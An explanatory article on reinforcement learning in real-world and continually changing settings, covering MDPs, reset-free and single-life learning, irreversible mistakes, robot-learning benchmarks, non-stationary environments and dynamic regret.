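# Reinforcement Learning in the Real World and on Benchmarks: Continual, Changing and Open Environments

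## What a benchmark task assumes about the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score over time, without being shown the right answers. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) counts among the field's landmarks AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped chambers that hold plasma in fusion experiments.

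Most reinforcement learning research uses benchmarks, which are standard simulated tasks that any laboratory can download. Benchmarks make methods easy to compare because each method faces the same task. But these simulated worlds can be restarted at any time, their rules don't change, and nothing in them breaks permanently. Homes and hospitals mostly lack these properties, and it is still unclear how well methods developed on benchmarks work there.

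### Agent, environment and return

Researchers call the learning program the *agent* and everything that responds to it the *environment*. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, the agent receives a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses using a rule called its *policy*, usually written $\pi$, which gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation.

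The standard mathematical model of all this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a tuple of four parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, add the customary condition that $P$ is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time.

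The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the interaction would then last about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps on average. How long that is in real time depends on how often the agent acts.

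The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

A related function, $Q^\pi(s, a)$, gives the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. Because $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, an agent can learn such values one step at a time. It compares its estimate for the present situation with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, then moves the first estimate part of the way towards that sum. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used this principle to train a neural network, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, from the pixels on the screen.

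A still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so DQN received the last four frames together. An environment is *partially observable* when an observation does not reveal the whole state. The partially observable MDP extends the MDP tuple with a set of possible observations and a rule that links them to states.

An *online* learner improves from experience it gathers as it goes, while an *offline* learner gets a fixed record of past experience and no new trials. (Some writers use "offline" more loosely. Behdin and colleagues apply it to any training before deployment, including training in a simulator.) The distinction matters mostly because of the cost of collecting data. In ordinary supervised learning, which works from labelled examples, researchers collect the data once and reuse them many times. In the usual reinforcement learning loop, they collect data repeatedly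 during training, as Levine points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*.

### One training run

A common test task is the hopper, a simulated one-legged figure that moves in two dimensions inside the physics engine MuJoCo. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version, the agent receives 11 numbers (torso height, angles, speeds) and sends back three torques, one for each joint, every 0.008 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is

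$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second and the last term is a small charge for effort. The 1 is a payment for staying upright, which means keeping the torso above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical.

The run begins with a reset, in which the program stands the hopper up with its torso at a height of 1.25 metres, give or take a tiny random variation. The untrained policy sends more or less arbitrary torques and the hopper falls over. That ends the *episode*, or attempt, and the program stands the hopper up again. The only penalty is losing the points that the rest of the episode would have brought. If the hopper stays up, the episode ends after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds.

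Learning algorithms have to treat a fall and a time limit differently. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the open-source library that supplies this task and many others, calls the fall a termination and the time limit a truncation. After a termination the algorithm counts future reward as zero, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the reward that would have followed. In the paper's example of a racing car, if the finish line terminates the episode, a policy that would crash just beyond the line loses no reward for the crash.

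*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced the algorithm TD3, reports runs on an early version of the hopper. Each run lasted 1 million steps, which at 0.008 seconds a step is 2 hours and 13 minutes of simulated time. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers switched off random exploration and averaged the score over ten test episodes, with the same body, floor and reward. Each run therefore included 2,000 test episodes and at least 1,000 training episodes, for a total of at least 3,000 restarts. The actual number was higher because early in training the hopper often falls, which ends the episode early. Over ten runs, TD3's best average score was 3,564, with a standard deviation of 115. Under the reward formula, if the hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps, it earned 1,000 points for that and about 2,560 for speed. This corresponds to about 2.6 metres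 per second, or 20 metres in eight seconds.

Atari experiments follow the same pattern. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced software that turns Atari games into reinforcement learning tasks in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. In their protocol, an agent plays 5,000 training episodes of a game, each lasting at most five minutes, and then 500 test episodes with learning switched off. To reduce the risk of tuning their algorithms to the test, they chose the settings on five games before running the algorithms on 50 others. But each agent still trained and was tested on the same game.

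### What the run takes for granted

Six conditions hold throughout such a run, whichever task it uses.

1. The world restarts on command. Reset is one of the two basic operations in the Gymnasium interface, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes as the standard for many environments. In *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, the restart happens automatically whenever an episode ends.
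2. The dynamics stay fixed. By Gymnasium's convention any change to a task's behaviour brings a new version number, so that an old name keeps its old meaning.
3. The set of situations is closed. The designer declares in advance which observations and actions are possible, and the test draws on the same world as the training. The hopper will never meet a stair.
4. The program supplies the reward. For the hopper it reads the exact speed from the simulator; for most Atari games it takes the change in the score.
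5. Failure is cheap.
6. Fresh data never run out. Anyone who needs more steps leaves the computer on for longer, or runs many copies of the task side by side.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) add another assumption, that the environment waits while the agent computes. They built a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and works a real joystick. The game keeps running during the roughly 165 milliseconds the loop from screen to joystick takes, and during the additional time a neural network needs to pick an action. Their results also suggest that the assumption of fixed dynamics can fail even between identically built robots. Policies that had learned for six hours on one robot scored worse on another in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but narrowly missed the ball. These results come from one laboratory with a handful of machines.

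Not all of these conditions come from the mathematics. Behdin and colleagues write that the MDP's assumptions rarely hold in deployment, and they name stationarity, ergodicity (roughly, that no mistake cuts the agent off from part of the world for good) and the ability to reset or revisit states. The standard MDP does assume stationarity, but its tuple does not include resets. An MDP can run forever, and Murphy covers such continual tasks alongside episodic ones, using the average reward instead of the sum. An MDP can also contain an *absorbing state*, which the agent cannot leave. The hopper's fall is formally an absorbing state, and the hopper can try again only because the benchmark resets the environment.

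Restarts, low-stakes failure and endless data are experimental habits that a researcher could drop while keeping the theory. A world whose $P$ drifts, or whose list of states was incomplete from the start, is harder to fit into the model. It is still formally possible. Gazi and colleagues note that any process becomes Markov if one takes its whole history as the state. But a history never repeats, so everything the agent knows about a state has to come from similar ones.

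### Why researchers built tasks this way

On the hopper task where TD3 scored 3,564, the same paper reports 2,997 for the rival algorithm SAC and 2,165 for another, PPO. The scores are comparable because every algorithm faced the same task, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the runs. Speed matters as much, and the Atari emulator produces up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's own rate. If 5,000 training episodes each last the maximum five minutes, they add up to 17 days of play on the console but take a little over four hours on the emulator, not counting the agent's own computing. Bellemare and colleagues also valued the games because other people had designed them, which kept the experimenter's bias out of the test.

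TD-Gammon learned to play superhuman backgammon by reinforcement learning, but early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon. A large set of varied games could test beliefs like this, so the field had reason to want one. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games, using the same network design and settings throughout. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits standard benchmarks with driving the field's successes but criticises them for making failures hard to diagnose.

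This arrangement also causes problems within benchmark research. Researchers using the same platform still scored agents in different ways, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reviewed the evaluation methods in use. Exact restarts make it easier to exploit flaws in a game. Mnih and colleagues mention an evolutionary method that used the emulator's reset to train repeatedly on identical sequences, and its strategies exploited design flaws in several games.

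Some applications fit the assumptions well enough. An agent for the racing simulator Gran Turismo learned entirely in simulation, and its developers then froze the policy, which beat champion human players. Gazi and colleagues attribute such successes to ample interaction with the target environment (or a faithful simulator of it) and to little change in that environment after training.

### A kitchen, for a year

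Suppose a robot with a camera and two arms has to keep one household's kitchen tidy for a year. It loads the dishwasher, wipes the counters and puts the shopping away. Its makers trained it in a simulated kitchen, much as others train the hopper.

Nobody resets the real kitchen after a bad attempt, so the robot starts the evening with whatever mess it left at noon, although some training methods have a robot undo its own mess between attempts. The dynamics also change as the gripper pads wear smooth and the family buys a dishwasher with a different latch. The robot may encounter something that was in neither the simulator nor the specification, such as a tortoise on the counter. No program computes a tidiness score, and the closest thing to a reward is a remark from whoever has just come home. A bowl that the robot knocks to the floor stays broken. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman,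 2026), one of several newer benchmarks that deliberately drop the usual conveniences, covers irreversible events like this. Practice is also scarce. Levine describes a robotic system that learned to grasp objects from about 600,000 attempts. At a hundred grasps a day, the kitchen robot would need more than sixteen years to match that, which is why records from other robots and other kitchens are so attractive.

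The tap, meanwhile, keeps running while the robot computes.

The usual discount factor is also too low for a job this long. If the robot acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives it an effective horizon of ten seconds. A year of round-the-clock operation is about 315 million steps, and a horizon that long would require $\gamma$ to be roughly 0.999999997. If strain on the arm in March burns out a motor in December, the burnout has practically no effect on the return computed in March with $\gamma = 0.99$.

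## Learning without resets

Without resets, the kitchen robot has to learn from one unbroken stream of experience. Researchers call this *non-episodic*, "reset-free" or "autonomous" learning, but they use these names for several different problems. A method that does well on one of these problems can do badly on another.

### Four different problems

In an *episodic* task, such as the hopper, the agent's score is the return of one attempt.

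A *continuing* task has no end. Keeping a house clean is an example, and everything the robot does there counts towards its score, including its clumsy early efforts. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, score such an agent by its average reward over its whole life:

$$\mathbb{C}(\mathbb{A}) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

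$\mathbb{A}$ is the learning algorithm itself, which keeps changing the agent's behaviour, and $h$ is the number of steps.

This is easy to confuse with *episodic evaluation after non-episodic training*, where, for example, a robot practises closing a door with nobody around to reopen it and is then tested on doors that start open. Only the tests count, so the robot can use its practice time in any way. Sharma and colleagues call this the deployment setting. Most earlier work on reset-free learning aimed to do well in it.

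In *single-life* learning, the agent has to succeed only once. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rescue robot that must fetch an object from a collapsed building. The robot may have practised in the building before the collapse, but it gets one long trial afterwards, without help. The trial ends when the robot has the object, and nobody needs the policy after that.

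Resets also come in degrees. If a reset happens with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, the transition probabilities during training become

$$\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s, a) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,P(\cdot \mid s, a) + \varepsilon\,\rho(\cdot)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. On average a reset then comes every $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Sharma and colleagues put ordinary benchmarks at one reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. A person who looks in on a robot every few hours or days would provide one every 100,000 to 1,000,000.

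### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An MDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy can take the agent from one to the other. (Sharma and colleagues call this "ergodic", but other writers often reserve that word for a stricter condition, that the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows.) An MDP with a fixed robot arm and a door is communicating, since the arm can always open or close the door again. If the arm can push a cup out of reach, the MDP is not communicating, because the arm can't get the cup back.

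Average reward is hard to interpret without this condition. Suppose a robot faces two unmarked one-way doors, one leading to a room where it earns 1 point per step forever and the other to a room where it earns nothing. The robot can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, its lifetime average is 0, however well it learns. If it could walk back, it would eventually find the better room, and the few steps it wasted would not affect its long-run average. In a communicating MDP with finitely many states, the best achievable average is the same from every starting state, so a learner that falls short of it does so because of how it learns, not because of an unlucky early choice.

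Destruction causes a similar problem. At ten steps a second, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance per step of wrecking itself lasts about 28 hours on average, while a robot with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance lasts about 116 days. If a wrecked robot gets no reward, both have a long-run average reward of exactly zero.

Resets hide this kind of risk. Shaik and Venkataraman write the probability that an agent is still in a recoverable state after $t$ steps as

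$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} (1 - q_\tau)$$

where $q_\tau$ is the risk of an irreversible mistake at step $\tau$. With a constant risk of one in 100,000, an episode of 1,000 steps goes irrecoverably wrong about 1% of the time, and the reset then repairs the damage. Without resets, the chance of getting through a million steps is about 0.005%. The product need not shrink to zero if the agent learns to lower its risk fast enough, which is the aim of safe exploration.

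In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's simulated tests, a robot arm moves objects to goals on a table. As the goals came closer to the edge, the share of reset-free runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. For agents with resets, the share stayed at zero. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended with an object permanently out of reach. They take this as proof that irreversibility causes the collapse. But the absence of permanent losses is nearly true by definition, because an object that the arm can retrieve doesn't count as lost. The equal rate of falls is more informative, since it shows that the shelf did not simply make the task easier.

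For worlds like these, Sharma and colleagues give the agent an extra action that calls a human. Each call uses part of a budget, and training ends when the budget runs out.

### Trouble even where everything is reversible

Learning suffers without resets even if the agent can recover from every mistake. Sharma and colleagues trained SAC, one of the standard algorithms from the hopper comparison, on two simulated animals and increased the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000.

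One task was a cheetah that runs forward on an endless plain. In theory, resets should make no difference to it, but its performance dropped drastically without them. The researchers attribute the drop to the way the algorithm learns values. It bases each estimate on the estimate for the next step, so a longer episode creates a longer chain of estimates. When they made the algorithm assume every 1,000 steps that no more reward would follow, the cheetah learned well again.

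The same method did not help the other animal, a fish that has to swim to a target. A cheetah can keep improving its stride as it runs, but a fish that has reached its target must swim away before it can practise again, and the task does not reward it for doing so.

### Environments that change by themselves

Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment instead of the algorithm. They built four tasks on an 8-by-8 grid in which the agent sees only the squares near it, and also used an existing food-collecting task with continuous movement. In the salad-making task, the agent has to find lettuce and carrots and combine them, and is rewarded only when the salad is complete. On the grids, all agents learned with double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce its overestimates of value. The researchers ran each condition with 10 random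 seeds and tested the policies on 100 new tasks.

In a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, agents trained on salad-making without resets solved 0% of the test tasks. Agents trained with a reset after each success or after 200 steps solved 12%. The researchers also trained agents in a world that changes by itself. In salad-making, this means that ingredients keep growing in random places. Agents trained in a changing world solved 70% without resets and 95% with them. The paper doesn't name the task for these two results, but it compares them with the same 0%, so they are probably from salad-making too. All the tests took place in the original static world.

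The rules of these worlds don't drift. The transition probabilities stay fixed throughout training and are just more random than before.

Without resets, agents in the static world got stuck in corners or in areas with no ingredients, where they found no reward to learn from. In a changing world, a carrot may grow beside a stuck agent. Such changes act as a soft reset because they keep putting the agent into new situations, though not into any particular starting state.

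Co-Reyes and colleagues measured this with a randomly acting agent on another grid task, a factory where the agent collects wood and metal from workers to make an axe. Their measure was entropy, which is higher when visits are spread more evenly over more states. Entropy rose from 6.2 in the static factory to 8.4 when workers moved at random with probability 0.1. This is equivalent to an increase from about 490 equally likely states ($e^{6.2}$) to about 4,400 ($e^{8.4}$).

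Their theoretical argument uses a *mismatch coefficient*:

$$\left\lVert \frac{d^{\pi^*}}{d^{\pi}} \right\rVert_\infty$$

This is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy $\pi^*$ visits a state and how often the training policy $\pi$ does. A known upper bound on the number of learning iterations grows with the square of this ratio. If the best policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the learner visits once in a million steps, the ratio is 10,000 and its square is 100 million. Spreading visits more evenly makes such extreme ratios less likely. The paper's own theorem about this assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover worlds with permanent traps.

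Too much change makes results worse. A change probability of 0.5 gave lower test scores than 0.1, even though it raised the entropy in the factory slightly more, to 8.6, so broad coverage is not enough. The static tests require plans with several stages, and when the surroundings change at every other step, such a plan rarely stays valid long enough for the agent to learn it.

A more deliberate approach is to make the environment easy at first. In a hunting task, the researchers added tame deer that walk towards the agent. Once the agent had eaten those, only the deer that run away were left. This worked better than rewarding the agent for intermediate steps. In one example, an agent that was supposed to make an axe got a bonus for picking up metal, so it kept dropping the metal and picking it up again, and never made the axe.

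These worlds are very small, and one experiment takes less than an hour on an ordinary computer. Some real environments already change in this way, as when a family moves things around a kitchen, but a closed door usually stays closed until someone opens it.

### A second policy that undoes the work

*Forward-backward* training has the robot open the door itself. Han and colleagues proposed a version in 2015, and Eysenbach and colleagues developed another, Leave No Trace, in 2017.

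1. The robot starts from whatever state the world is in. For a fixed number of steps it follows a *forward policy*, which earns the ordinary task reward $r$ for closing the door.
2. It then switches to a *backward policy*, which earns a different reward, $r_\rho$, for bringing the world back towards the original starting states. Here that means opening the door.
3. After another fixed number of steps it switches back and tries to close the door again, from wherever the backward policy left it.
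4. The robot learns from this experience throughout. In the final test it uses only the forward policy.

Later methods mostly change what happens between attempts. R3L replaces the backward policy with one that seeks unfamiliar states, so the next attempt starts somewhere new and nobody has to define a starting state to return to. VaPRL gives the agent easy versions of the task as goals, then harder ones as it succeeds. MEDAL trains the backward policy to return to states like those in demonstrations of the task, so some attempts begin close to success and others far from it. Gupta and colleagues (2021) train an agent on several tasks together, chosen so that the end of one is a useful start for another.

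In all of these approaches, the agent must also learn how to behave between attempts from the same unbroken stream of experience, so time it spends opening the door leaves less time to practise closing it.

### The EARL benchmark

Sharma and colleagues compared three of these methods on EARL, a set of six simulated tasks. Agents got a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, while a comparison agent got one every 200 to 1,000. All the agents used SAC as the underlying algorithm. The table shows the final test scores (maximum 1), averaged over five runs, for the three tasks that give a reward only on success.

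| Training method | Mug to a coaster | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the two easier tasks, a good practice method can make up for the missing resets, and on the mug task it does better than frequent resets. All the reset-free methods failed on the peg task, although they had demonstrations of both inserting and removing the peg. They also failed in a simulated kitchen with a microwave, burner and cabinets, where the best of them scored about −2,640 and the agent with frequent resets scored 1,204. The paper's text also reports that R3L beat frequent resets on a task where a four-legged robot walks to target positions. This looks like a mistake, because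 the paper's table lists −186 for R3L and −42 for frequent resets, and higher is better.

The results for average reward during training are quite different. On the door task, the standard algorithm averaged 0.37 per step during training, slightly more than forward-backward training at 0.33, although its final policy scored 0 in the test. This is probably because an agent can close the door once, leave it closed and collect reward at every step, while learning very little about open doors. The forward-backward agent loses reward each time it reopens the door, but its final test score is perfect. VaPRL did better than both during training, at 0.57, so practice doesn't always reduce lifetime reward.

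Training without frequent resets also made policies less sensitive to where they started, because an agent that always starts in the same place doesn't learn much about the rest of the table. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while the forward-backward policy lost 14.3% and the VaPRL policy lost 2%.

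### Succeeding once

An agent with only a single life may not have time to learn a reliable policy. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent starts with recorded experience from a related world and must finish the task in a world that differs in some way. One of their agents had learned to travel to a distant point and then had to do so in a strong crosswind. Another, a simulated cheetah, encountered hurdles for the first time.

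The obvious approach, continuing to train the old policy with SAC, often fails because the agent drifts into states that its recorded data doesn't cover, where its value estimates are unreliable. If it overestimates the value of these states, it may stay in them.

Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, pays the agent to return to familiar ground. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states in the old records from states in the current life. If $q(s)$ is its estimate of the probability that state $s$ came from the records, the agent's reward becomes

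$$r'(s) = r(s) - \log(1 - q(s))$$

A state that looks 90% familiar earns a bonus of 2.3, and one that looks 10% familiar earns about 0.1. Because the records also contain plenty of mediocre behaviour, QWALE weights each recorded example by $\exp(Q(s,a) - b)$ when it trains the discriminator, where $b$ is the estimated value of the agent's current state. Examples with a higher estimated value than the current state count for more, so the bonus encourages the agent to move towards the goal as well as back to familiar states.

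Each agent had at most 200,000 steps to succeed. Over four simulated tasks with ten lives each, QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 lives, while continued SAC training succeeded in 19. An older imitation method, which uses a similar bonus without the weights, succeeded in 26. The difference between QWALE and SAC was largest on the crosswind task, where QWALE succeeded in 8 lives and SAC in 1. On the mug task, QWALE succeeded in 9 and SAC in 7, a difference that could easily be chance with so few lives.

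Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and they modified the simulated cheetah so that it could get up after landing on its back. This assumption may not hold for a robot in a collapsed building.

### Robots with few human resets

More recent work mostly starts from *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks trained beforehand on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A robot that uses a VLA can do part of the job from the start, but it still has trouble without resets.

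In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) further trained two VLAs on 16 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Both models reached 65% success with a reset before every task, but only 37% and 25% with a reset every four tasks, and 0% and 2% with a reset every 32. Success fell partly because the demonstrations typically began with the arm in one fixed pose, while without resets each task began wherever the last one had left the arm. Moving the arm back needs no human, and doing so raised the success rate of one of the models, SpatialVLA, by 25 percentage points at the four-task interval.

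The objects were harder to deal with because they gradually scattered and fell out of reach. At the 32-task interval, SpatialVLA's success rose from 14% to 64% when the researchers also reset the scene every time an object had left the table or the arm's reach. Training the robot to put objects back did no better than the rare resets alone. Learned resets did better in EARL, perhaps because its door cannot fall out of reach. Wu and colleagues point out that a robot can also lose an object while it practises putting things back. However, their method for detecting out-of-reach objects reads positions directly from the simulator, and a real robot would have to work them out from camera images.

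Fewer resets produced more adaptable policies, as in EARL. SpatialVLA succeeded on 64.3% of scenes with crowded or overlapping objects when trained with a reset every four tasks, compared with 55.2% when trained with a reset before each task.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results on a physical robot. Its system, FIND, controls a robot arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. There are eight tasks in four opposite pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. FIND never tries to restore a particular scene. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are currently possible, and the system picks one at random, favouring those with low recent success. If the robot has lately succeeded at one possible task 90% of the time and at another 50%, it practises the weaker one five times as often. The same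 model compares pictures from before and after the attempt to decide whether it worked, so no human has to supply the reward.

The VLA stays frozen while a smaller network learns corrections to its movements. The robot uses a correction only when the predicted improvement is large enough. Over five training runs, average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests judged by people. The starting policy had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task.

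In one representative six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to intervene 30 times. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position in 21 cases, could not separate objects in 7, and could not reach an object in 2. That averages one intervention every 12 minutes, although the longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. This is far less work than resetting the table by hand 456 times, but at the same rate a kitchen robot running around the clock would still need help 120 times a day.

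Two other projects handle the reset differently. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine as an ordinary program, so the robot doesn't have to learn how to undo the task. When the task is plugging a graphics card into a motherboard, the program finds the slot with a camera, pulls the card out, checks the grip and carries the card to a waiting position. *ReBound* (2026) trained a real vehicle to drive around a laboratory track and used a separate policy to recover it after collisions. The vehicle's driving improved substantially after about 600 episodes, and it drove continuous laps in the second half of training. A comparison method kept colliding until late in training. The researchers trained each method on the real track only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

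FIND works in large part because its tasks come in pairs of opposites. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not extend to tasks that leave nothing useful to do next, as many cooking tasks do.

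## Environments that change over time

After six hours, the cubes on FIND's table could be anywhere, but the drawer still slid as it had at the start. The environment's state had changed under the same rules. A robot that works for a year also encounters changes in the rules, such as a drawer that swells in damp weather and begins to stick.

### Changes in the rules

An environment is *non-stationary* if, for at least one state $s$ and action $a$, there are two times $t$ and $t'$ at which

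$$P_t(\cdot \mid s, a) \neq P_{t'}(\cdot \mid s, a) \quad \text{or} \quad R_t(s, a) \neq R_{t'}(s, a)$$

The first inequality is a change in dynamics. As the kitchen robot's gripper pads wear smooth, the same grip on a wet glass fails more often. The second is a change in reward. If the family decides that the pans should hang from hooks, the pans behave as before, but the old way of tidying them no longer earns reward. When only the reward changes, an agent that has learned a model of $P$ can plan for the new reward without more practice. Learned values $Q(s, a)$ can go out of date in either case, because they depend on both $P$ and $R$.

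Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sort changing environments by scope and by driver. The *scope* is the list of things that change. Besides transitions and rewards it can include the sets of states, actions and observations, and the link from states to observations, which changes when grease films over the robot's camera. The *driver* is the cause. It is passive if the agent's actions have no influence on the change, as with the seasons, and active if they do. A hybrid driver combines the two. Pads wear faster the more the robot grips, so their wear is at least partly active. (There is also a "stationary" driver, for agents whose tasks vary but come from one fixed distribution.)

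Change can also be sudden or gradual. In a *piecewise stationary* environment, the rules stay fixed for a while and then change abruptly, as when a new dishwasher arrives. When change is gradual, no rule changes by more than $C\,|t - t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$, for some constant $C$.

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment: the agent's own actions, outside influences such as seasons and ageing hardware, goals that people revise, and "emergent novelty", or situations that never came up in training. Revised goals change the reward function $R$, and outside influences mostly change the transition function $P$. Novelty doesn't fit the definition of a changing environment so well, because a situation missing from training may have been possible under the same rules from the start.

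Changes caused by the agent's own actions are also a doubtful case. One of their examples is Lyft, whose software matches riders with drivers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. But if the state includes every driver's position, this is an ordinary transition under a fixed $P$, and it looks like a change in the rules only to an agent that can't see those positions.

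### A hidden season

Suppose the kitchen robot also takes out the rubbish, either by a short path across the lawn or by a long one round the drive. In summer, which lasts half the year, the short path works 95% of the time. In winter it is icy and works 50% of the time. The long path works 80% of the time all year.

The garden's rules are fixed for an observer who sees the season, because the season is then part of the state and the probabilities within each season never change. But an observer who doesn't see the season finds that the short path's success rate falls from 95% to 50% every autumn and recovers every spring. Non-stationarity therefore depends partly on what the agent can observe.

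A robot that can observe the season takes the short path in summer and the long one in winter, and succeeds on 87.5% of its trips. A robot limited to one fixed choice does best by taking the long path all year, which succeeds on 80% of trips. A long record of past trips doesn't help this second robot, because the short path's yearly average of 72.5% isn't its success rate in either season.

Khetarpal and colleagues show that any MDP with changing transitions or rewards is equivalent to a stationary, partially observable MDP whose full state is the pair $[s, t]$, with the time $t$ hidden. Conversely, Gazi and colleagues note that data from a stationary process with a hidden state look non-stationary. Other learning agents also make the world look non-stationary, because their changing policies are a hidden part of it.

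The equivalence does not solve the problem, because the time $t$, like a whole history, never repeats. But it helps when something recurs or follows a pattern, and then adding a calendar or a thermometer to the robot's inputs may help more than a better algorithm. Wear on the robot's pads, however, does not reverse with the seasons. Khetarpal and colleagues also note that if the rules can change in any way, no consistent signal remains to learn from.

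### Averaging and tracking

The simplest way to estimate a quantity is to average everything seen so far. Suppose a noisy signal has mean 0 for 1,000 steps and mean 1 from then on. 100 steps after the change, the running average is about $100/1{,}100 = 0.09$. It takes 1,000 steps after the change to reach 0.5 and 9,000 to reach 0.9.

The alternative is to move the estimate $m$ a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new observation $x$:

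$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m)$$

An observation $k$ steps old then has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$, so old data fade out. After $n$ steps at the new mean, the expected estimate is $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.99997 after 100.

The price is noise that never averages out. If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance of the estimate settles at

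$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{2k} = \frac{\alpha}{2 - \alpha}$$

times the variance of the signal. For $\alpha = 0.1$ this is $0.1/1.9$, or about 5%, which is the precision of an average over only 19 observations.

| Estimate | Mean 10 steps after the change | Mean 100 steps after | Noise variance, as a share of the signal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 after 1,100 steps, still falling |
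| Constant step, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.005, permanently |
| Constant step, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.65 | 0.99997 | 0.053, permanently |

Gradual change gives the same trade-off. If the mean rises by 0.001 at every step, the estimate with $\alpha = 0.1$ eventually lags it by 0.009, and the estimate with $\alpha = 0.01$ lags it by 0.099. The running average falls further behind as long as the rise continues.

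The rule for learning values one step at a time has the same form. With a constant step size, an agent can therefore track changing values, but only for states it keeps visiting, because its estimate of a state's value doesn't change between visits.

### Regret when the best action keeps changing

How far must any learner fall behind? Most of the theory starts from the *bandit*, a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. The $K$ actions are called arms, after slot machines, and arm $k$ has a mean reward $\mu_t^k$ between 0 and 1 that may change with $t$. The *dynamic regret* compares the agent with an oracle that picks the best arm at every step:

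$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu_t^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\mu_t^{a_t}\right] \right)$$

where $\mu_t^*$ is the highest mean at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the arm the agent chose. An older measure compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight, which is much more forgiving. If one arm pays 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and the other arm does the reverse, an agent that stays with the first arm throughout has a regret of zero by the older measure. Its dynamic regret is $T/2$.

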